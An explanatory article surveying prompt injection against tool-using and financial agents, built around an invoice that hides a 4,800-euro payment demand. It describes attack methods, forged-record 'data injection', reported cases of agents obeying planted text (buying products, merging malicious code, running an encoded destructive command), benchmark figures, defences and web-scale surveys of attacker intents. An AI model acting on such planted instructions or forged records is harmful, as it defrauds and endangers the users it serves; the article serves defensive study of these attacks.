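# Prompt injection against tool-using and financial agents: kinds of attack and the case for finer taxonomies

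## How can text that an agent reads become a command?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, and the software then serves the attacker instead of the user. When language models only answered questions in a chat window, a successful attack mostly produced a wrong or embarrassing answer. Attacks could do more harm once developers turned the models into agents, which carry out a task over several steps by calling tools. These tools are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, open a file or send money. An agent reads what each tool returns before it takes the next step, and outsiders write much of that material, including emails, web pages and invoices.

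Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence inside a text for translation overrode the order to translate it. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that someone other than the user can carry out the attack by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the model then retrieves.

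### An invoice, step by step

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that can read files and make payments from the firm's bank account. A user asks it to summarise a supplier's invoice for office chairs, which comes to 1,240 euros. Below the total, the invoice also contains a one-sentence request to pay 4,800 euros to an account the user has never heard of.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps. The agent receives its prompts; it may fetch background documents from a database; it may reason about a plan; it generates a tool call; the surrounding software executes the call; and the result is added to the agent's context. The context is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step.

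On the first pass, the context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions) and the user's request for a summary. The model then generates a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool and its inputs, in this case the file reader and the invoice's file name. The application, not the model, opens the file and runs the model again with the invoice's text added to the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the same procedure, in which the application appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message labelled "tool".

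On the second pass, the context contains the system prompt, the request, the model's first call and the whole invoice, including the sentence about the 4,800 euros. The model can write the summary and finish, or it can generate a call to the payment tool that is as well formed as the first call, with the amount and account number copied from the invoice. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's interface) from semantic authorization (the task, purpose and destination permit the operation). Conventional permissions determine only whether the agent may use a tool at all, and this agent is allowed to use the payment tool.

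If the payment goes out, the bank's confirmation returns as another tool result, and on the third pass the model writes a good summary of an order for chairs. Many interfaces display only the final response or a rough list of actions, as Dong and colleagues point out, so the user may see nothing odd.

The attacker in this story sends an invoice, with no password and no direct access to the firm's computers. How much he can gain depends on the agent's tools. Without the payment tool, the same sentence could distort the summary but not move money. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

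### One stream of text

A model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for the next one:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The system prompt, the user's request and the supplier's invoice are all part of the input from which the model predicts its output. Developers separate them with special markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and Wang and colleagues stress that the model processes everything as one text. The markers influence the prediction but don't isolate any part of the text from the rest.

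In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field meant for, say, a customer's name, and a careless program pastes it into a query, where it runs. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the name can never run as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token, and that defences try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

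*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly role markers affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. The researchers wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in every role marker in turn, then trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was in use. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifiers could learn only the trace left by the marker itself. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text that reads like a user's request but carries the marker for tool output. If the marker determined the representation, the "user" reading should have been close to zero, but in three of the models it was between 79 and 88 percent. The representation depended much more on the text's style than on its marker.

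Such a classifier shows what information the activations contain, but a model could in principle contain that information without acting on it. A second result links the confusion of roles to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. When Ye and colleagues reworded attacks to keep the argument but remove the imitation of a trusted role, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, which is better evidence of causation than the correlation is.

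A stray command will not always take over an agent. In one of the same paper's experiments, in which an agent summarised a web page, a plain fake command from "the user" worked at most 2 percent of the time on all but one of the models tested, and 26 percent of the time on the other. The models were released in 2025, and a blunt demand for 4,800 euros would probably fail against most of them. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models recognise familiar attacks from training but still do not identify where text comes from. They cite human testers who get close to 100 percent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a model's low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one.

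### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the context as

$$C = (s, u, d)$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the outside data: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, stored memory. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u* and treat *d* as material to work on. The attacker adds a text *x* somewhere in *C*. In a direct injection, *x* goes into *u*, and the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect injection, *x* goes into one of the segments of *d*, and the attacker is a third party. The invoice is a case of the second kind, with the sentence about the payment as *x*.

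The victim usually differs too. In an example of direct injection from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a customer orders a car dealer's sales bot to drop its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. If that works, the dealer loses money, whereas in the invoice attack the user does.

Pasted text falls between the two. Greshake and colleagues mention an attack in which a website secretly adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The instruction is then part of *u*, although the user didn't write it and may not have read it. Damianakis and Psounis give text quoted inside a user's message no more authority than a web page, which seems right because trust depends on who wrote the words.

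In their formal statement of the problem, the attacker looks for the text *x* that maximises the *probability* that the model's response meets his objective. A model usually draws its output at random from the predicted probabilities, so an attack using the same invoice can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

### The ranking of authority

Because the architecture does not separate commands from data, developers try to train the model to do so. They rank the sources of text and teach the model to follow the higher-ranked source when sources conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on such rankings, defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, based on how much the designer trusts its source.

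OpenAI's version puts rules that nobody can override first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that even hints from context can override. (The *s* above covers both system and developer messages.) Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from 2026, still presents this chain of command as the core of the Model Spec. Other vendors' rankings look broadly similar, though Damianakis and Psounis caution that they are not a standard and that vendors differ on details such as how much weight to give the model's own earlier turns.

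"No authority" is a stronger rule than "lowest rank". *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels, $L_0$ to $L_4$, with the platform's rules at the top and data and tool outputs at the bottom. The model must follow the higher-ranked instruction if instructions from two levels conflict, and both if they are compatible. In the invoice example, the user wants a summary, and a sentence in the invoice calls for a payment. An agent can do both, so the rule, taken literally, allows the payment unless the platform's or the developer's instructions forbid unrequested payments.

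Under OpenAI's rule, the model should treat an instruction inside a tool result as information about the document, so the question of conflict does not arise. The model might mention in its summary that the invoice contains an odd request for money. But users often want an agent to act on what it reads, so OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to delegate authority to outside text. Whether a sentence is legitimate or hostile can then depend on the task.

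An injection violates the ranking because words from *d* determine an action that only *s* or *u* could authorise. The ranking describes what developers want, but models do not reliably comply with it. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how, despite the dedicated training developers typically use to instil the hierarchy, a model can give too much internal weight to a lower-priority request, so that an unsafe request outweighs the system's constraint.

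### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, though people often use the terms as synonyms. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to extract content the model has learned to refuse. An injection overrides the developer's or user's instructions with text that has no authority to do so. Damianakis and Psounis make this distinction and add that if there are no developer or user instructions to override, the attack is not an injection, however it is phrased.

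The invoice is an injection but not a jailbreak. Safety training gives a model no reason to refuse an ordinary act like paying 4,800 euros, and the payment is wrong only because the user did not ask for it. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the reverse case, a jailbreak that is not an injection, with the "grandma" exploit, a role-play in which the model speaks as a kindly grandmother and hands over forbidden material. Sent to a model with no system prompt, it defeats the safety training but overrides no one's instructions. An attack can also be both. If text in the invoice made the agent write directions for building a weapon instead of the summary, it would override the user's request and defeat the safety training.

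*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* draws the line between jailbreaks and injections differently. It treats "be safe" as a system instruction, so a jailbreak is a user overriding the system, much as an injection is a tool result overriding the user. This is tidy, but the first definition is more useful for agents that handle money, because it makes clear that a model can be excellent at refusing harmful content and still pay the wrong account.

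### Counting successes

Researchers mostly report two figures for an agent under attack. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their aim. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent completed the user's task despite the attack.

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents manage email, chat, travel bookings and a bank account. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, paired every user task in an environment with every attacker's goal in that environment. The bank had 16 user tasks and 9 attacker's goals, which made 144 cases, and the four environments had 629 cases in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the total at over 900 now. In one banking case, which resembles the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay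 a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to his own account. A fixed program determines the outcome by inspecting the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Suppose the invoice agent goes through 100 such cases, with these invented results:

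| | Attacker paid | Attacker not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summary | 15 | 70 |
| No correct summary | 5 | 10 |

The attack success rate is (15 + 5)/100, or 20 percent. Utility under attack is (15 + 70)/100, or 85 percent. AgentDojo's stricter definition counts a case only if the agent also caused no adversarial side effects, which leaves 70 percent. The difference is the 15 cases in which the user received a correct summary but lost 4,800 euros, so readers need to know which definition a published figure is based on.

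Neither figure means much alone. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An incompetent agent can also look safe, because it may fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. More capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was because weak models often failed in this way. AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, to check whether the agent can carry them out at all. If the invoice agent completed only half the payments its user asked for, an attack success rate of 20 percent would be more worrying, since some attacks may have failed only because the agent could not make the payment.

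The number of attempts also matters. AgentDojo sometimes tests each case against several attacks and counts the case as lost if any one of them works. If three wordings each succeed in 20 percent of cases, their combined success rate can range from 20 percent, if they all succeed in the same cases, to 60 percent, if they succeed in entirely different ones. The combined rate applies to a supplier who can try each wording in a separate invoice.

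## When does outside text count as an attack?

Whether a text is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. A document might contain the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is content for the agent to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and another that depends on the sender. An email requesting details of a company's planned stock market listing may be routine if a colleague sent it and an attack if a stranger did.

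Several benchmarks use a simpler definition, under which an attack occurs when input data contains a prompt. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, call this condition necessary but not sufficient. Recipe websites contain instructions such as "bake at 350°F", and a cooking agent that ignored them would be useless. A defence built on the simple definition must either block the recipe or let through an email that orders the agent to send out all customer data. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) extends this criticism to agent security in general, arguing that the definition determines which violations an evaluation can detect.

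Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection by two conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$\sigma \notin A \quad \text{and} \quad H(a, h, o) = 0$$

Here σ is the source of the instruction that led the agent to take action *a*, and *A* is the set of authenticated sources, meaning logged-in users and the system's own processes. The history *h* is what the agent has done so far, and *o* is the user's objective. *H* equals 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. The supplier's demand for 4,800 euros meets both conditions if the agent pays, because the supplier is not an authenticated source and paying doesn't serve the user's request for a summary. The baking temperature meets only the first condition. No existing system can compute *H* or trace an action to its instruction with certainty. Siu and colleagues present these functions as ideals that real defences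 approximate, for example by asking a second language model for a verdict.

One of Siu and colleagues' examples fits their formula badly. A user asks for the ingredients for tonight's dinner, and the recipe page contains text telling the agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. But they also set *H* to 1 because paying serves the order, which by their definition means there is no injection. Their general condition for a secure action doesn't resolve this, since it allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective. The conflict arises because *H* is assigned to the purchase as a whole, while the user left the choice of ingredients to the recipe but not the choice of card. A usable test therefore has to cover the details of an action, such as the account, the amount and the recipient.

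Under a working definition, an instruction in outside text is a prompt injection if its author seeks an effect that the user's authorised task does not cover and that the system's policy does not allow that source to request. Applying this definition requires knowing the task, the policy and the effect the author is seeking.

An attack may not have the effect its author intended. Chang and colleagues label an attack by what its author designed it to do, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and the label should stay the same. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark for AI screening of job applications, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes. The two rules are compatible. If an agent ignores a hidden payment demand in an invoice, the invoice is still an attack, but an unsuccessful one.

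### Hard cases

A security article that quotes an injection is not an attack, because its author wants to inform readers and doesn't seek to affect any agent. If an agent obeys the quotation anyway, that is a malfunction. But a filter that looks for suspicious wording can't distinguish such a quotation from an attack, and a model trained to disregard such wording may wrongly omit it when translating the article.

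*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 1,168 test items in which obeying, processing and ignoring an inserted text produce different outputs. In one item, the model must list the universities named in a passage, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the text, one that includes Stanford in the list has processed it as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

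Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, obeyed the inserted text in 52.2 percent of cases and ignored it in 3.5 percent. After SecAlign, a form of training against injections, it obeyed the text in 0.7 percent of cases and ignored it in 29 percent. None of the 48 configurations of models and defences did well on both measures. The inserted questions were harmless and fixed in advance, so these figures are better evidence of lost content than of resistance to a determined attacker.

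Suppose a website carries a note from its owner to AI summarisers. If the note says the article has since been corrected, the agent can use it as information, because a reader of the summary would want to know. If the note tells the agent to recommend the owner's shop, the effect is outside the task, and no sensible policy would let a web page choose the agent's recommendations. The second note is an attack even if it is polite and in plain view. A survey such as Google's count of malicious injections on the web, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, needs a rule for classifying such notes.

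A message telling AI agents not to crawl a site is harder to classify. The owner wants to stop something the user has asked for, so if the agent gives up, the message meets both of Siu and colleagues' conditions and counts as an injection. That seems wrong when the owner only wants to keep machines off their own pages. The system's policy can settle the matter. If the developer has told the agent to honour such notices, the owner has the authority to make this particular request. If the policy doesn't cover them, the agent would do better to tell the user about the notice than to stop without explanation. The same message would be an attack if a rival posted it in a comment under the owner's article, since commenters have no say over access to the site.

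Chang and colleagues discuss a case in which a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, where an attacker had included a destructive command. Claude rejected the command when it was written plainly but carried out an encoded version. They treat this as an injection, which fits their rule that delegated authority remains bounded by the user's task and the system's policy. The user had delegated only the steps needed to get a working computer. If a user instead told an agent to do whatever a document says, the task would rule out almost nothing, and the only limit would be the system's policy, such as a cap on payments.

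An email from a malicious employee raises the opposite problem, because the system may treat all internal mail as trusted. A definition that required an untrusted source would miss this attack. Chang and colleagues hold that labelling a source as trusted does not authorise every instruction from it. A policy therefore has to specify what an employee may request. It might allow a request for the time of a meeting, but not a request to send the salary file to an outside address.

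Job applications are also difficult because, as Barach points out, the screening model reads a document supplied by the person it is assessing. If a CV contains an invisible instruction to award top marks, that is clearly an injection, because the recruiter asked for an assessment and no policy lets applicants set their own scores. But most hidden text in real CVs contains no instructions.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections, by their definition, in 2,030, or about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of these consisted only of data, such as a list of skills in white letters on a white page. The shares they report imply that about 140 CVs contained an instruction. These counts are estimates, since manual checks put the detector's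 precision at 86 percent. The rate of prompt injection in these CVs therefore falls from about 1 percent to about 0.07 percent if only text containing an instruction counts as an attack.

### Planted data

Applicants were hiding keywords in their CVs before recruiters commonly used language models. In the older of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from 2019 to 2023, when the likely targets were keyword searches and conventional CV parsers. It rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell in 2025.

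General-purpose injection detectors mostly miss such text. In a test set with 100 manipulated CVs among 10,000, PromptGuard found 5 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged most of the honest CVs. A hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so Zhang and colleagues' own detectors look for text that software can extract from the file but a person can't see on the page.

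An applicant who invents skills on a CV is only making a false claim about himself. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different deception, in which planted text passes for a record that the system produced. When an agent retrieves an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and an outsider writes the body. The attacker formats part of the body to look like the start of another email from a sender the user trusts. Ordinary software still treats the whole text as the body of one message, but the model may mistake it for two messages and treat the second as coming from the trusted sender.

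Choi and colleagues split the agent's data into a trusted part $D_T$, such as the sender field, and an untrusted part $D_U$, such as the body. *I* stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. If *M* is the model and ∥ means "with the following text added", the two kinds of attack are

$$M(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx M(I \parallel D_A, (D_T, D_U)) \quad \text{(instruction injection)}$$

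$$M(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx M(I, (D_T \parallel D_A, D_U)) \quad \text{(agent data injection)}$$

The input on the left is the same in both lines. In the first, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In the second, it behaves almost as if the text were part of its trusted records, and it continues the user's task on false premises. Hidden keywords in a CV fit neither line, because the model correctly treats them as part of the applicant's document. Choi and colleagues exclude them from agent data injection for this reason.

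Researchers demonstrated the attack on products in use. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser build a text summary of each web page that gives every button a number. A product review that imitated an entry in this summary, using the purchase button's number, led an agent to buy a product when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. In another demonstration, three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) were asked to review an outsider's code and merge it if it looked good. The outsider's description of the code contained a fake record of the review step that showed harmless code as its result, and the agents merged the real, malicious code without examining it.

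Asking the user for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's confirmation message didn't specify which element the agent was about to click. The coding agents showed their reasoning to the user, but it was based on the forged record, so the merge looked safe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

### What the tests measured

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own, without an agent. The 157 test cases contained planted records in emails, calendars, web pages and similar data. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. They returned the attacker's version in 31 to 43 percent of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format that marks fields with quotation marks and braces, and in 33 to 100 percent when it was on web pages. The imitation didn't have to be exact, since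 GPT-5.2 still gave the false answer in 38.8 percent of the JSON cases when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs. Using a complete fake record mattered more than matching the punctuation, as fragments that did not form a valid record succeeded in only 12 to 20 percent of cases.

The agent tests added 108 attacks with planted data to AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces, and used an agent based on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction attacks succeeded against this agent in 0.2 percent of cases, while the planted-data attacks succeeded in 49.1 percent. This gap probably overstates the inherent difference between the two kinds of attack, because developers have had time to train models against the older attacks. Only 9 of the 108 new attacks took place in the simulated bank, too few for an estimate specific to financial agents.

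Defences designed for injected commands barely helped. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, detected none of the 108 attacks, although it caught about a third of the instruction attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a second model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. Unsurprisingly, it let 94 of the 108 through, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14 for human review but gave the right reason for only one.

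Some other measures worked better, at very different costs. Choi and colleagues measured the completion of ordinary tasks with no attack present:

| Defence | Success of planted data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by written rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

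The random labels are codes that an outsider can't guess, so a forged sender field lacks the right code. The labels fail when the agent processes a whole list without relying on a particular field. For example, an agent that added up a transaction history included a fake transaction even though its label was wrong.

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. In the tests without an agent, Choi and colleagues also tried deleting quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. The attacks' success rate on JSON fell to 3 percent or less, but the models' accuracy on clean data fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent, because web addresses and file paths in harmless text also contain these characters.

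### One name or two?

Choi and colleagues classify agent data injection as a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker has the same access as in other indirect injections and exploits the same failure to separate parts of the context, and the victim can suffer the same harm, such as an unwanted purchase or malicious code. Zhang and colleagues use the term even more broadly, to include hidden keywords. A practical argument for a broad definition is that a firm that buys protection against prompt injection will probably expect it to cover a forged sender. If the category excludes such attacks, the vendor may never test for them.

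Damianakis and Psounis use a narrower definition, in which the attacker writes the text so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. A forged transaction doesn't fit this definition because it contains no instruction. Counting false facts as injections also makes the category hard to limit. It would include an invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number, even though an agent asked to pay it would be following the user's instruction exactly, and a human clerk could make the same mistake. It would also include a false news report that leads a trading agent to sell shares, and an ordinary lie in a visible part of a CV.

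The test results support using separate names for instruction attacks and data attacks. If Choi and colleagues had pooled their 935 instruction attacks and 108 data attacks, the agent without added defences would have had an overall attack success rate of about 5 percent. That figure would obscure the fact that the agent was nearly immune to the known commands but failed in almost half the cases with planted data. The remedies also differ, since a developer can separate commands from data perfectly and still leave the agent unable to tell a real record from a forged one. Using separate names is not a reason to leave planted data out of a security test.

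From here on, *prompt injection* means an attack that contains an instruction, and *false-data attack* means one that contains no instruction but plants false facts or records for the agent to act on. False-data attacks include the hidden keywords that misstate an applicant's skills, the altered account number and the fake review of the code.

Some attacks combine false records with commands. In another of Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, a user told a coding agent to apply the fix recommended by a software project's maintainer. An attacker posted a comment that appeared to come from the maintainer and recommended a malicious command, which the agent ran. Choi and colleagues count this as data injection because the false part is the commenter's name. But the comment also contains the command the attacker wants run, so it is a prompt injection under the narrower usage, and the forged name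 helps get the agent to comply.

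## What do attackers want the agent to do?

The sentence in the supplier's invoice is meant to get money. Most of the injected commands that researchers have found on live web pages have other purposes, such as making an agent print random numbers or praise a shop. Nearly all the evidence about what attackers want comes from web pages, because researchers can search billions of them, whereas a company's invoices and emails are private.

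### Grading intents by harm

The most detailed scheme is in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report sorts attacks into four levels by the harm they would cause if an agent obeyed. Its examples come from data that the company's own systems collect.

Low severity covers commands that spoil the agent's output without lasting damage, such as making it repeat one word thousands of times. Medium severity covers attempts to bias a decision outside finance, such as a hidden order to rate a job candidate as extremely qualified. High severity covers unauthorised transactions and attempts to get a scam past an AI moderator or make an assistant recommend a phishing site. Critical severity covers deleting data, crashing machines and extracting confidential information, including the system prompt.

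Unit 42 ranks a leaked system prompt one level above an unauthorised transfer. A bank might rank them differently, because the transfer is an immediate loss, while the leak can help an attacker prepare the next attempt.

The most common intent in the telemetry was irrelevant output, at 28.6 percent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 percent and evading AI moderation at 9.5 percent. Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages or injections these percentages are based on. The report's case studies overrepresent unauthorised transactions, which account for four of the 12 cases. They were not among the top three intents in the telemetry, so their share there was at most 9.5 percent. The four cases involve running shoes, a donation, a subscription to an AI service and a transfer of 5,000 dollars.

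Unit 42 also catalogued 22 techniques for placing commands in web pages and wording them. Simple techniques were the most common. Plain visible text made up 37.8 percent of the delivery methods, and social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2 percent of the methods of persuasion.

### How common each intent is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides better counts. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as injections after checking the context. Most of the rest were harmless text, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

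The 12,000 injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across 285 hosts (roughly, individual websites). Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound because a phrase search misses disguised commands and many in languages other than English.

To study intent, the researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines. They grouped all 15,387 injections by meaning and labelled the groups by hand, sometimes giving an injection more than one label. More than half (8,469) were meant to corrupt the agent's output, 4,093 to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors, for example by asking for a response that only a machine would give. Attackers used 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 157 contained destructive commands or similar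 instructions for a computer, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or the system prompt. The researchers had no category for payments, and for 2,632 injections they could not determine a purpose beyond overriding the agent's task.

The typical author seems to be a website owner who dislikes scrapers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6 percent of the injections on their own pages, while 1.8 percent were in visitors' comments. Counting injections also overstates how many people are involved. One command, which tells the agent to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times, all on a single host.

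Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and then had people check the results. As in the other scan, most of the initial matches were educational. Google sorted the real injections into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, deterrence of AI agents, data theft and destruction, and classed only the last two as malicious.

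Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login.

Google judged the attacks to be unsophisticated. Most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and they didn't use the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. This is partly because Google searched for phrases familiar from known attacks, which a careful attacker would avoid.

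Destruction makes up 14.2 percent of Unit 42's cases, but the closest category in the larger scan, the one with the 157 commands, makes up only about 1 percent. The samples are probably too different to compare directly. Khodayari and colleagues describe how they selected and checked their pages, while Unit 42 says little about what its telemetry covers, so the 1 percent figure is the better guide to the public web. Even so, it includes only commands that a phrase search can find.

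### Demands for money

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also from April 2026, describes ten injections that his employer, the security company Forcepoint, found by searching for four stock phrases. Two were aimed at payments. One directed the agent to a donation link, and the other told it to send $5,000 through PayPal. The rest included attempts to obtain an access key, delete files, open an administrator's page and make an assistant refuse to answer.

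The PayPal demand was on a website that Unit 42 had already reported, so the two security companies together describe at most five separate cases involving payments.

Sewani considers the PayPal text ready to use in an attack, because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps to follow. But a joke or an experiment could be just as specific, and the name of the PayPal account contains the word "shifty", which a serious fraudster might have avoided. The page with the demand for an access key may have been a puzzle, because its text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden string that players look for in hacking competitions.

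Researchers at Zscaler, another security company, found stronger evidence of fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns they documented. One was a payment scam that posed as software documentation, and the other was a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages, which makes it unlikely that the pages were jokes.

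Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against these attacks and advertise it in their reports, so they have a commercial reason to choose alarming examples and to interpret them as crimes. The cases can still be real, and both companies list the websites so that others can check them. Google sells AI systems and has an interest in showing that it can handle the problem. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google and Forcepoint reports in the week they appeared, described the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. The figure of eight pages in a million helps put that claim in proportion.

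Payment demands may still be more common outside public websites. Someone who wants to rob a firm through its invoice agent would put the command in an invoice and send it to the firm, rather than post it on a public website and wait for the agent to visit. None of these searches could find such an invoice.

### A combined table of intents

The surveys use different labels for many of the same aims. The table below groups these aims by the action in the injected command and lists the capability an agent needs to carry it out.

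| Intent | Labels in the surveys | Who is harmed | What the agent must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output | Irrelevant output, prank, resource exhaustion, garbage injection | The user, and whoever pays for the computing | Write text | A page orders a summariser to return random numbers |
| Exclude or expose machines | Anti-scraping, deterrence, data protection, bot identification | The user whose task stops, or nobody if the policy honours such notices | Write text or fill in a form | A sign-up form contains a request that only an AI would follow |
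| Promote something | Search promotion, review manipulation, reputation manipulation | Users who rely on the advice, and competitors | Recommend, rank or cite | A footer presents one betting site as the only trustworthy one |
| Obtain a favourable verdict | Recruitment manipulation, moderation bypass | The organisation that relies on the verdict, and its customers | Score, approve or reject | A scam advertisement orders an AI reviewer to approve it |
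| Move money | Unauthorised transaction, financial fraud | The account holder | Pay, buy or subscribe | A page orders an agent to send 5,000 dollars |
| Obtain information | Data exfiltration, sensitive information leakage, system prompt leakage | The owner of the information | Read private data and pass it on | A hidden comment asks for an access key |
| Destroy data or stop a machine | Data destruction, denial of service, command injection | The owner of the data or machine | Run commands or change a database | A page orders an agent to delete all files |

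The table leaves out Google's "helpful guidance", since a note that only adds context to a summary is not an attack. It also leaves out the 2,632 injections without a clear purpose.

### Where intents blur

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and buy a good pair of running shoes for under 100 euros. A shop's page contains a hidden instruction to describe its own pair as the best on the market. The shop asks only for a recommendation, but the agent acts on that recommendation and buys the shoes, so the user pays for a pair she would not otherwise have chosen. In the table, this attack starts as promotion and ends with money moving. If the agent could only suggest shoes, the user could have compared them before paying.

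Unit 42 reserves its medium severity level for bias in non-financial contexts, so the severity of the shop's instruction depends on whether the agent can buy things, which the instruction alone doesn't show.

Severity can also depend on facts about the attacker. In Unit 42's cases, a command to write a glowing review of a spa has medium severity, while a command to recommend a betting site has high severity. Both ask for praise, but the second is worse because the site impersonates a well-known betting company, which a defender would have to investigate the site to learn.

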